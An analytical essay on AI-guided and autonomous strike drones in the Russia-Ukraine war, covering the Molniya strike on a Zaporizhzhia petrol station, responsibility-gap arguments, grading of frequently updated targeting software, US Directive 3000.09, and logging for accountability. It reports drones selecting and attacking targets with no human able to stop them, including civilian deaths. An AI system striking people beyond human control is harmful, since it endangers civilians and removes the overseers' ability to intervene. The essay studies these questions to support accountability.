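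If the account is accurate, this happened well before the strike in Zaporizhzhia, and the dead were soldiers. That may be why Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, refers only to the first such deaths that *Russia* is believed to have caused. But the evidence for the test is weak. It comes from a manufacturer speaking at a press event, and without video nobody could be certain that these drones killed the men, rather than something else on a busy battlefield.

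Mykhailo Fedorov, the recently dismissed defence minister, was better placed to know. In an interview in Kramer (2026), *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, he said Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot. The tests were strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea, and the weapon was not in mass production. But Fedorov is also an enthusiast for robot warfare, and he named this weapon among the technologies he might work on in the private sector. Meduza found no reports of deaths from the tests.

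This is in tension with Ukraine's stated policy. According to Particle News, Ukraine's military and government say that official doctrine bans full autonomy in the final stage of targeting and that humans keep the key decisions. In September, after Fedorov's interview, the defence ministry said that in its trial of lock modules, a human still decides whether to strike.

The ban and the Crimea test can be reconciled if the ban covers weapons in regular service but not experiments. An army may reasonably want to know what such a weapon can do, particularly when its enemy is already using one. But a test against real targets is also an attack, and the law of war has no exemption for tests. The people under the drone face at least as much risk as they would from a weapon in regular service, because the software is less mature. The ministry could remove much of the doubt by saying whether its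 policy applies to experimental strikes and who may approve an exception.

### The Molniya on the five questions

The software appears to have selected the target in Zaporizhzhia, but there is a serious argument that the operators did. If they sent the drone to one particular petrol station, they selected the station, and the software only had to choose where on the site to hit. That would be closer to refining a point of impact, as homing weapons do, than to selecting a target.

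The argument works only if the drone could not attack anything outside the station. Propane tanks also stand beside houses, restaurants and workshops. If the software would have dived at any tank it recognised along the way, the operators chose only a direction and a type of target, and the software chose the particular tank. None of the published accounts mentions a boundary on where the drone could attack. Without one, the Molniya fails this question, though with one it may pass, at least for a strike like this.

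The drone could strike only once, and its operators had given it a destination and a class of target. These constraints limited what it could attack, but the class consisted of objects that are normally civilian, and the destination was in a city. The operators could set limits, and apparently set almost the opposite of those the ICRC recommends.

The drone apparently had no link from launch, so nobody could stop it. An FPV drone, by comparison, flies unsupervised for seconds or perhaps a minute or two after it loses its link. If this drone took off near the front line and flew at 100 km/h, it needed more than eight minutes to cover 14 km. A person can walk 700 metres in that time, so whoever launched it could know almost nothing about who would be near the station, or in front of the apartment building, when it arrived.

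The drone's behaviour is also hard to predict. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described it to Kramer as a preprogrammed tool that its makers had trained in virtual reality. Training in simulation is cheap and can cover many situations, but a simulated street may leave out an awkward building or parked crane that the drone will meet on a real one. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, believes that the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes so they can fix them. If he is right, they launched it over a city knowing that they couldn't yet predict what it would do.

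A drone with no pilot can still hold evidence about the people behind it. Someone loaded this one with images of the terrain on the way to Zaporizhzhia, and someone trained its software on propane tanks. An investigator who can read the images and the software can learn more about what these people intended than the wreck of an ordinary FPV drone would reveal. The computer's origin is less useful, because Nvidia says it doesn't sell the module in Russia and can't track each one after it reaches resellers, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). No public report names the officer who ordered the flight or the crew that launched the drone, so outsiders still don't know who was responsible.

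### Is anyone fairly answerable?

Some opponents of autonomous weapons object to them even when they work well. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, calls the capacity to select targets autonomously "a moral line" in an article that the AI Incident Database carries. One reason for drawing a line there is that such weapons may leave a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which nobody can fairly take the blame. The argument goes roughly like this:

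1. People are fairly answerable for a harm only if they acted freely, could foresee the harm and were able to prevent it.
2. The commander can't foresee which object the software will pick, and the developer can't foresee where and when an army will use it.
3. Software isn't a moral agent, so blaming it makes no sense.
4. When the software picks wrongly, therefore, nobody is fairly answerable.

The first premise is largely uncontroversial. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives similar conditions: a free choice, knowledge of the circumstances and the capacity to act on one's intentions. The third premise is hard to deny for a drone that recognises propane tanks.

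The second premise is the weak one, because it is unclear how much a person has to foresee to be responsible. A soldier who lays an anti-tank mine doesn't know which vehicle will set it off. But if he lays it on a road that school buses use, nobody would accept this as an excuse. Being able to foresee the kind of harm is enough to make him responsible.

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, uses this point to defend autonomous weapons. He argues that people can control a weapon through the choices they make before launch, even if they have no contact with it afterwards. They choose the place and time of the attack, how long the weapon can operate and what its sensors must detect before it strikes. Wood thinks the weapon only carries out these rules mechanically, so he avoids saying that it "decides" anything.

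In Wood's main example, an anti-tank weapon uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car, but not reliably from a bulldozer or a large farm machine. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or use it over farmland only at night, when enemy tanks may be about but farmers probably aren't. The software is no more accurate at night, but there are fewer objects for it to mistake for a tank, which is the effect of $N_O$ in the formula above.

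Wood argues that a commander who ignores the bulldozers is still in control but uses that control negligently. He compares the commander to someone who fires a gun blindly into the air. The shooter can't say where the bullets will land but is plainly responsible for firing them.

Wood's argument is convincing about responsibility but much less so about protection. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a controlled system to respond to the moral reasons of the people behind it, which Wood rejects as too demanding. His counterexample is a thermostat, which stays under its owner's control even if it makes the room too cold for a visitor who is ill. But if a blind shot and a badly set thermostat both count as controlled, then showing that a weapon is under control only identifies whom to blame, not whether the weapon is safe to use. Wood would probably accept this, since he treats control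 as a minimum condition and says that careless commanders can still act wrongly.

He also attaches conditions. Users must know the weapon's weaknesses, its use should be narrowly limited in area and time, and it must not keep learning during its mission. He assumes that everyone acts in good faith and tries to follow the law.

### Signing for an attack in advance

Devitt suggests a procedure that would make Wood's answer more practical. Patients can sign an advance care directive to specify which treatments they want if they become unable to decide. Devitt proposes a similar *advance control directive* for the period when nobody can communicate with an autonomous weapon. The commander would first work with the system in trials and simulations, slowed down if it normally reacts too fast for a human to follow. With experts' help, the commander would then set out what the weapon may and may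 not do, and would answer for the result, including harm that results from omissions in the directive.

The proposal moves the careful thinking to a stage when there is time for it. An FPV pilot may have six seconds to confirm a target, whereas a commander could spend a week on a directive. The directive would also help with the opposite of a responsibility gap, in which an army blames whoever was nearest. Devitt describes soldiers who take the blame for a decision even though their role in it has shrunk so far that they no longer understand or control it. A crew that only loads a file and launches the drone could easily end up in this position.

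Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illness takes turns that neither patient nor doctor imagined. War is hardly more predictable. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, won't change its mind, and that an army can limit it to a few functions that people are able to plan for. That seems reasonable for a weapon that attacks radar transmitters at sea, but is doubtful for one that searches a city.

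A sound directive also requires good information. Devitt argues that a commander who was given partial information, selected to serve someone's agenda, didn't decide freely enough to be morally responsible. Much of the blame would then shift to whoever held back the test results.

### A petrol station as the target

The strike in Zaporizhzhia is a poor example of a responsibility gap. If the Ukrainian account is right, people chose a petrol station in a city and chose propane tanks as the class of object to attack. A petrol station is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Kramer calls the targets civilian objects, and none of the reports suggests that this station supplied the army. Without a military justification, the strike was wrong because of what people set the drone to attack, and it would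 have been just as wrong if the drone had worked perfectly.

Anyone who sends an armed, experimental aircraft low through a city can foresee that it may hit a building. This makes the operators comparable to Wood's blind shooter even if, as a defender might argue, three people died because the drone hit an apartment building that nobody told it to hit.

Armies can also foresee how often errors will occur. Molfar and AIN remark that even a 25% error rate wouldn't matter much to a side with enough cheap weapons. This is true for the attacker. If each of six drones independently has a 75% chance of hitting a proper target, at least one will succeed in 99.98% of raids. But an average of one and a half drones per raid will go wrong, and over a city those drones come down among people. A commander who plans on such a rate can't claim afterwards that the errors were unforeseeable, although he couldn't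 have known what each stray drone would hit.

Being morally answerable doesn't guarantee a conviction. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime or whether a prosecutor must prove that the accused meant to attack civilians. The answer could decide a case about the people at the apartment building. It matters less for the civilian petrol station, because choosing it as a target looks deliberate.

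Wood's argument only partly passes this test. It explains well why the people behind the strike are answerable, because the drone acted within limits that they had set. But those limits did not protect the people of Zaporizhzhia, because they directed the drone at a civilian target. Wood excludes such cases from the start by assuming good faith. He argues that no rule would matter to actors in bad faith, so there would be little point in discussing control. This goes too far, because rules can also help courts, sanctions authorities and other governments act against people who ignore them.

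An advance control directive would have a similar weakness, because a commander who signed one listing propane tanks at petrol stations would be creating evidence against themselves. An army that attacks civilians would therefore either not write one or keep it secret. The unencrypted code that Ukrainian officials describe may be the closest thing to such a directive. It could show what class of object the developers chose, but not who approved the flight.

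The responsibility gap is more plausible when everybody has been careful. Suppose an army tests an anti-tank drone hundreds of times, gives the commander all the results, and sends the drone at night to a field where the army expects only tanks. If the drone then attacks an ambulance for a reason no one could have foreseen, perhaps nobody deserves blame. But the same can happen when a fin breaks on a well-maintained missile, and people usually call that an accident. The state can still investigate, compensate the family and stop using the software until it understands the fault. The gap becomes a strong objection if armies start describing foreseeable errors as unforeseeable accidents, which is easier to do when the software is hard to explain.

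Ukraine's tests in Crimea could fall anywhere between the cases of the careful army and the strike on the petrol station. Fedorov didn't tell Kramer which classes of object the drones were looking for, how large an area they searched or who approved the strikes. On both Wood's and Devitt's accounts, someone should have decided all three before the first drone took off.

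## Grading software that changes in the field

A commander who decides in advance what a drone may attack, where, and for how long assumes the drone will behave as it did in testing. A drone with a lock module may not, because the maker may have replaced the software since the test. Anyone grading these drones for human control has the same problem, and must also choose what the grade applies to.

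### What gets the grade

Catalogues and news reports usually identify drones by model name, but one name can cover very different weapons. Litnarovych, in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*, reports that the Vyriy-10, one of the most widely used drones at the front, now comes with the TFL-1 lock module as standard. Older drones with the same name may have no lock. The LITAVR, a Ukrainian drone that hunts other drones, gained a target lock without a change in its final cost, according to *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system*, so a buyer couldn't tell the versions apart by price either.

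The Turkish Kargu-2, a loitering munition, shows how misleading it can be to give a named weapon a single grade. According to Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, a UN panel reported that the Kargu-2 was used in Libya in March 2020 to attack militias without human supervision. Its maker, STM, replied that an operator fully performs its missions, but before the panel's report STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". Whichever account of Libya is right, the Kargu-2, like the Lancet, needs a separate grade for each mode.

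A configuration (one combination of airframe, module, software version and settings) is precise enough to test, but there are many of them. Ukraine has approved the TFL-1 module on the Kolibri 10 Advance, according to 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку*, and on the smaller UB60D, according to *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified*. With the Vyriy-10, that makes three airframes. The module has three modes, so there are nine configurations even without counting software versions.

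An assessor could also grade a unit's practice, including which modes a brigade allows, how close its pilots must get before they lock on, and whether anyone watches the recordings afterwards. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, counts three to six people in a typical FPV strike, including a commander who decides to attack, so much of the control lies outside the drone. The assessor could instead grade a single strike, which is what a court would care about. That takes the most facts, because the assessor has to know what the pilot saw, which software was running and when the link failed.

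Bondar and Mande want to widen the definition of an autonomous weapon further, to include the software that commands drones, such as a system that merges sensor data and assigns targets. If such a system picked a truck and the pilot only confirmed it, a perfect grade for the drone's tracker would not cover the step where the target was selected.

An army that buys modules needs grades for configurations, a brigade commander needs them for practices, and a prosecutor needs them for strikes.

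### The argument that the frameworks fail

A sceptic can argue that the criteria for human control don't work on field software at all:

1. The frameworks grade a weapon with a documented design that stays the same.
2. Lock modules differ between units and change within weeks.
3. A published grade therefore describes a weapon that is no longer in use.
4. Such a grade can't tell anyone whether a human controls the weapon in use now.

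There is good evidence that results differ between units. Makers sell modules separately from airframes, and units buy some of them directly. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* retells a Le Monde report that one frontline unit tried TFL-1, hit the target with all of its first ten launches and ordered 30 more modules. Another unit, the 412th Nemesis brigade, bought 100 modules and hit with roughly half of its first 20 strikes. If both units had the same chance of success and 20 of the 30 launches hit, the probability that the first unit's ten would all be hits is only about 0.6%. Something differed between the units, perhaps the crews, the terrain or the jamming. A grade based on the first unit's trial would have misled the brigade even if both units had identical software.

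There is less evidence on how fast the software changes. According to CSIS, target recognition needs continuous updates with real-world data because the enemy keeps improving its decoys and camouflage. CSIS also says that Ukrainian developers often build on open-source software, which makes updating easier. Unmanned Airspace reports that the Ukrainian defence ministry supplies developers with battlefield datasets through two platforms. A developer who has fresh footage and a reason to use it will probably release new versions often. But "within weeks" is a reasonable inference rather than a documented fact, because makers don't seem to publish how often they release updates.

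The hardware changes quickly too. In September 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced in *Defence Forces arsenal expands with 650 new unmanned aerial systems* (2026) that it had approved 650 systems since the start of the year, including 238 strike copters. That is about 17 new systems a week, including more than six strike copters.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to keep up with software changes. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware in weeks, so Ukrainian firms encrypt the software on board. That encryption also keeps an independent investigator who finds a wreck from reading the software. Ukrainian officials say they could read the code from a Molniya, but nobody can count on the next drone's code being readable. The maker can still read its own software, and the ministry that buys it can be given access, so encryption hinders public grading more than grading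 in general.

How quickly a grade goes out of date also depends on what the updates change. Suppose that changes which alter the grade come at random, on average once every $T$ months. The chance that a grade is still right $D$ months after the test is then

$$P = e^{-D/T}$$

For a missile whose relevant behaviour changes every five years, a six-month-old grade has a 90% chance of still being right. For a module updated every two months, the chance is 5% if every update changes an answer to the five questions. If only one update in ten does, $T$ rises to 20 months and the chance to 74%. Frequent updates therefore support the sceptic's case only if they also change who selects the target, what limits the attack, or something else the grade covers.

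### One airframe, four configurations

The same FPV airframe can fly without a module, with a module that has target lock, with one that also suggests targets, or with one that chooses them. In the table, the radio link fails shortly before impact in the first three cases, and the drone that chooses its own target flies without a link from launch. Bold marks an answer that differs from the one for target lock and that new software alone could bring about, assuming the module's computer is powerful enough.

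| | No module | Target lock | Lock with suggested targets | Autonomous choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the target? | The pilot | The pilot, unless the software loses the target and resumes on a lookalike | **The pilot, if they can judge what is in the box; otherwise mostly the software** | **The software, within the class and area the crew set** |
| What limits bind the attack? | One strike; battery; the pilot's choices | One strike; battery; seconds to a few minutes alone | Same as with lock | **One strike; battery; any limits on area, class and time that the software enforces** |
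| Can anyone stop it? | Until the link fails | Until the link fails | Same as with lock | **Nobody** |
| Can the user predict it? | Mostly, except where it comes down after link loss | Well on open ground, less well near trees or traffic | **As with lock, but the user must also know what the software mislabels** | **Only if the user also knows what else is in the area** |
| Can it be traced to a responsible person? | To the pilot and the commander | Also to whoever approved the tracker | **Also to whoever trained the recognition software** | **To the commander and the developers; there is no pilot** |

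A soldier can see the physical change when the module is fitted. After that, a software update can let the drone suggest targets, which can change three of the five answers, or choose targets itself, which can change all five. An inspector who looked at the drone before and after the update might not see any difference.

The hardware still limits what the software can do. A computer that can barely run a patch tracker can't recognise trucks, whatever software is installed, so an assessor who knows the chip can rule out some configurations without seeing the code. This works less well on a drone with a Jetson Orin, which can run all of them.

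The four drones would also fall into different legal categories in the United States. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) doesn't apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, which probably includes the drone with no module. A drone with target lock is a semi-autonomous weapon, and it remains one if its software suggests targets, as long as the operator controls the selection. A drone that chooses its own target is an autonomous weapon and needs approval from senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The same airframe can therefore move from outside the directive to its strictest procedure, and the change from suggesting targets to choosing them may need no new parts.

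### Grading the use, the version and the process

One solution is to apply the criteria to the conditions in which the drone is used. If a pilot locks on to a lone tank in an empty field from 300 metres, most versions of the software would get the same grade. The pilot has chosen the tank, the drone flies on its own for 12 seconds, and there is nothing nearby that the tracker could confuse with the tank. A rule that allows the lock only in such conditions protects people even if the maker changes the software every week.

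This shows that the sceptic's opening premise is too strong. Some criteria depend on a stable design, above all reliability and the user's knowledge of how the weapon fails, but limits on area and time and the absence of civilians mostly don't. Bode even argues that patterns of use define what states come to accept as human control, whatever the official principles say. But grading how a weapon is used works less well on busy roads and in villages, where a grade matters most, because the result there depends on how that week's version of the tracker handles two similar trucks.

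Where software changes in the field, a grade can apply to a specific version and expire. A hypothetical grade might read "armour mode, software version 12, on a 10-inch airframe, tested in daylight on roads with other vehicles, valid for 60 days or until the next update." It should expire even if the software hasn't changed, because the first snow or a new kind of camouflage net can make the tracker behave differently.

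Retesting is the obvious problem, because showing an error rate below one in 200 takes about 600 filmed attacks per version. A maker that released a version every month would need about 7,200 a year. Developers can avoid much of this by running the old and new versions on the same stored videos. If both follow the same object in 4,950 of 5,000 videos, people only need to study the other 50. The earlier test results then largely apply to the new version, including the errors that both versions share.

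Replayed video, however, shows only what the camera saw while the old version was steering. If the new version would have turned left instead, the recording doesn't show what its camera would have seen next. Replays can catch a tracker that now picks the wrong truck, but testing new steering requires simulation or real flights.

An assessor can also grade the process that produces the versions rather than each version. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish *direct control*, such as an operator's ability to override the machine, from *indirect control*, the trust one can have in its performance. Once a locked drone loses its link, the operator has no direct control, so any remaining control depends on how well people prepared. An assessor could ask whether the maker tests every version on lookalikes, whether pilots learn what has changed, whether units report wrong hits, and who can withdraw a faulty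 version the same night.

These questions still apply when the software changes. But a careful maker can still release a bad version, and tidy paperwork doesn't prove that a maker was careful. A good grade for the process also doesn't show that anyone controlled a particular strike. For Russian drones, outsiders can't see the process at all and have only wreckage, videos and what officials choose to say.

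The sceptic's argument works against a grade that carries only a model name, but not against one that also states a version, the conditions of use and an expiry date. The more detailed grade is less convenient to publish, and most of its readers would have to be inside the army.

### Legal review and retesting

The oldest tool for grading such software is Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol, which requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty binds both Russia and Ukraine, but they don't have to publish the result, and neither seems to have published a review of a lock module.

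It is hard to decide when a software update makes a weapon "new". If every update does, lawyers would have to review each one, and the reviews would soon become a formality. If only a new airframe does, an update could let a drone choose its own targets without any review. It would be sensible to require a review when an update changes one of the five answers. Better tracking in shadow wouldn't require one, but a function that searches for a lost target would. The United States hasn't ratified the Protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of modifications as well as of new weapons.

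The directive has the most detailed public rules for software that changes. After the first operational tests, the U.S. Department of Defense requires suitable tests of any further change to make sure it hasn't degraded critical safety features. A new or revised operating state requires extra tests, and a change in how the system moves between operating states may require testing the whole system again.

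A module might have three states: manual flight, locked on, and target lost. When it loses the target, it ends the attack. An update that improves matching in poor light doesn't change these states, so a fairly short test may be enough. An update that makes the drone search for a lost target and resume the attack adds a "searching" state and a route from it back to "locked on". This second update might be only a few dozen lines of code, but it creates the risk that the drone picks the wrong truck. The American rule would catch it because the rule sorts updates by what they do, not by their size.

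The directive also treats fast change as an advantage. Tests must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the AI on new data, and officials who approve an autonomous weapon must verify that people can correct unintended behaviour in time. These requirements are a good argument against equating control with a fixed design.

The directive requires even a semi-autonomous weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its users intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. A lock module without a link can't get that input, so it would have to break off. That would require something like a timer, which CSIS's descriptions of Ukrainian modules don't mention. The directive is more lenient about approval. As a semi-autonomous weapon, an American lock module would need tests and a legal review, but not approval from senior Pentagon officials.

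None of this binds Ukraine, and the American text is changing. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews thereafter. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the defense secretary how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a hasty revision shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement. If the criteria change every year, graders should also record which edition they used.

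### Approval and certification

Ukraine already has a formal approval procedure, which the ministry calls codification. According to CSIS, the authorities list AI modules as separate components, in line with NATO standards, so that the army can buy them in quantity. They also approve complete drones, such as the Kolibri 10 Advance with its module. Codification therefore provides most of what is needed to grade a configuration, except the software version.

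Grading is mainly meant to get useful weapons to the front quickly, and it is unclear how far an approval applies to later software. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence called its September 2026 trial the first large test of automatic guidance with a single scenario and clear criteria. In its account, the ministry doesn't say whether the procurement recommendations cover the next version of each module. The trial used multirotor drones of more than 10 inches that could carry at least 2 kg. A module that passed on one of them may steer less well on an 8-inch drone, which weighs less and reacts differently to wind.

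The ministry could also store a *hash*, a short string of characters calculated from the software file, for each approved version. Changing anything in the file changes the hash. The pilot's ground station could check the module's hash before launch and show whether it matches an approved version. The maker would not have to reveal any code to the unit, and an enemy who captured the hash would learn almost nothing from it.

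In April 2026 ARI, an American advocacy group, proposed certification to the US Congress. Before winning a contract, a maker would have to show that its system met standards including robustness, human oversight and explainability. It would also fill in a standard *model card* with the tests performed, representative training data, known failures and suitable uses. A card that a pilot could read in a minute would be enough for a lock module.

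ARI wants all this before the contract because it thinks the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. That approach suits a large American programme better than a module whose maker retrains it after delivery. A certificate issued in January would not be evidence about the retrained version that pilots fly in June. The model card is still a good idea, but makers would have to issue a new one with every release that changes targeting.

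ARI also proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human to decide before an autonomous attack, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. The Ukrainian pilot in the intercepted video confirmed within about six seconds and might narrowly have met such a rule. Compliance would be easy to check, but the rule covers only the time for judgement, not how well the pilot can see the target.

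### What logs and video can prove

Most of these tools describe what a drone should do, so someone has to keep records to find out what it did. Bondar and Mande write that Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, includes live video streaming with AI analysis. They recommend that the US military systematically analyze missions afterward to learn how autonomous systems behave and where they fail. There doesn't seem to be public information on how much of its strike video Ukraine stores or for how long.

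A useful log of a locked attack would be short, with the software's hash, the mode, the pilot's and commander's identities, a picture of the marked object, and the times of lock-on and link loss. An assessor could use it to check who selected the target, how long the drone flew alone, and whom to ask about the attack.

A locked FPV drone is a bad place to keep such a log because it destroys itself. The ground station can record everything up to link loss, and a scout drone may film the impact. Between link loss and impact there is often a gap of 10 to 40 seconds when the software does all the steering and nobody records its view. If the picture at lock-on shows a green truck and the scout's video shows the drone hitting the same truck, the gap hardly matters. If the video shows it hitting a different truck, investigators can tell that something went wrong but not whether the tracker drifted,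 lost the target or jumped to a lookalike. The drone could store its last images in a protected chip, but the enemy might recover a chip that survives the explosion.

People can also tamper with logs, or switch logging off before an attack they want to hide. One defence is to send a hash of each record to a separate authority as soon as the record is created. If somebody later alters the record, its hash won't match the one the authority holds. Hashing can't expose a strike that nobody logged, but comparing the number of drones issued with the number of launches logged would show which units have many missing records.

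A picture of the marked object takes perhaps 200 kilobytes, so storing one for each of the 200,000 strikes that Ukraine claimed in June 2026 would take about 40 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Finding people to review the pictures is harder. Reviewing 200,000 at one minute each would take more than 3,300 hours a month. Reviewers could instead look at a random sample of one in a hundred, plus every strike after which someone reported civilian harm.

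### The objection from necessity

These may sound like the concerns of people who aren't being bombed. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* quotes Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh: "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible." Hoskins expects international law always to conflict with that to some extent. He also calls the idea of a human in the loop "nonsensical" because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. If he is right, Ukraine would bear the burden of a safeguard that doesn't work.

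Defenders of testing should account for the harm that delay causes. Suppose a brigade launches 1,000 FPV drones a month and a lock module raises its success rate from 15% to 75%, the midpoints of the ranges CSIS reports. Waiting a month for a certificate would mean 600 fewer hits, and some Ukrainian soldiers would die as a result. Even if the true gain is a third of that, 200 hits is a large loss for a month's wait. Meanwhile, Russia has kept improving its V2U, without the ethical and legal limits that bind Western countries, according to Bondar and Mande.

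The objection is strong against tests that delay a simple tracker for months, but much weaker against requiring a version number, a log and a one-page list of known failures. These take little work, and Ukraine has its own reasons to want them. Developers need to know which version missed and why. Errors can also harm Ukrainians, because the villages near the front are mostly Ukrainian, as are many of the soldiers close to the targets, and recognition software can't reliably tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one. The September trial shows that the ministry can organise a common test in wartime and considers it worth doing.

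Necessity doesn't suspend the rules on verifying targets and protecting civilians. They apply even in a war of self-defence, and they already allow for military needs by requiring only what is feasible. A crew under fire can do less than a maker in a workshop, which is a reason to put most of the burden on makers and the ministry, who have more time, and very little on the pilot.

The testing required should also increase with what the software takes over from the pilot. A patch tracker could go to the front after a short common test, with better evidence collected in use. Software that suggests targets should first be tested for how often it mislabels civilian vehicles. A drone that chooses its own target needs the full procedure, because no pilot will catch its mistakes. Ukraine's ban on full autonomy seems consistent with this approach, but UNITED24 Media reports that the country has no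 official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons, and Ukrainian law did not define them when CSIS did its interviews. The ban can have little effect until someone decides which configurations it covers.

An emergency may still justify skipping a step. Directive 3000.09 lets the deputy defense secretary waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A US legislative provision summarised in AGORA, a database of AI rules, would require the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of Congress of any waiver within 30 days. The notice would give the reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration, in a secret annex if necessary. Ukraine could use the same arrangement with a committee of its parliament. It could then use the drones immediately, and people outside the ministry would know that a test had been skipped and how long the waiver was expected to last.

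Secrecy is the hardest part of the objection to answer. If a published note said that a tracker loses trucks in shadow, Russian drivers would know to park there. Full public grades are therefore too much to ask during the war, but inspectors with security clearance and allies who pay for the drones could see them. Germany, which is paying for the Shrikes with Skynode S, could ask for a record of versions and known failures as a condition of the next contract, probably without delaying a delivery.
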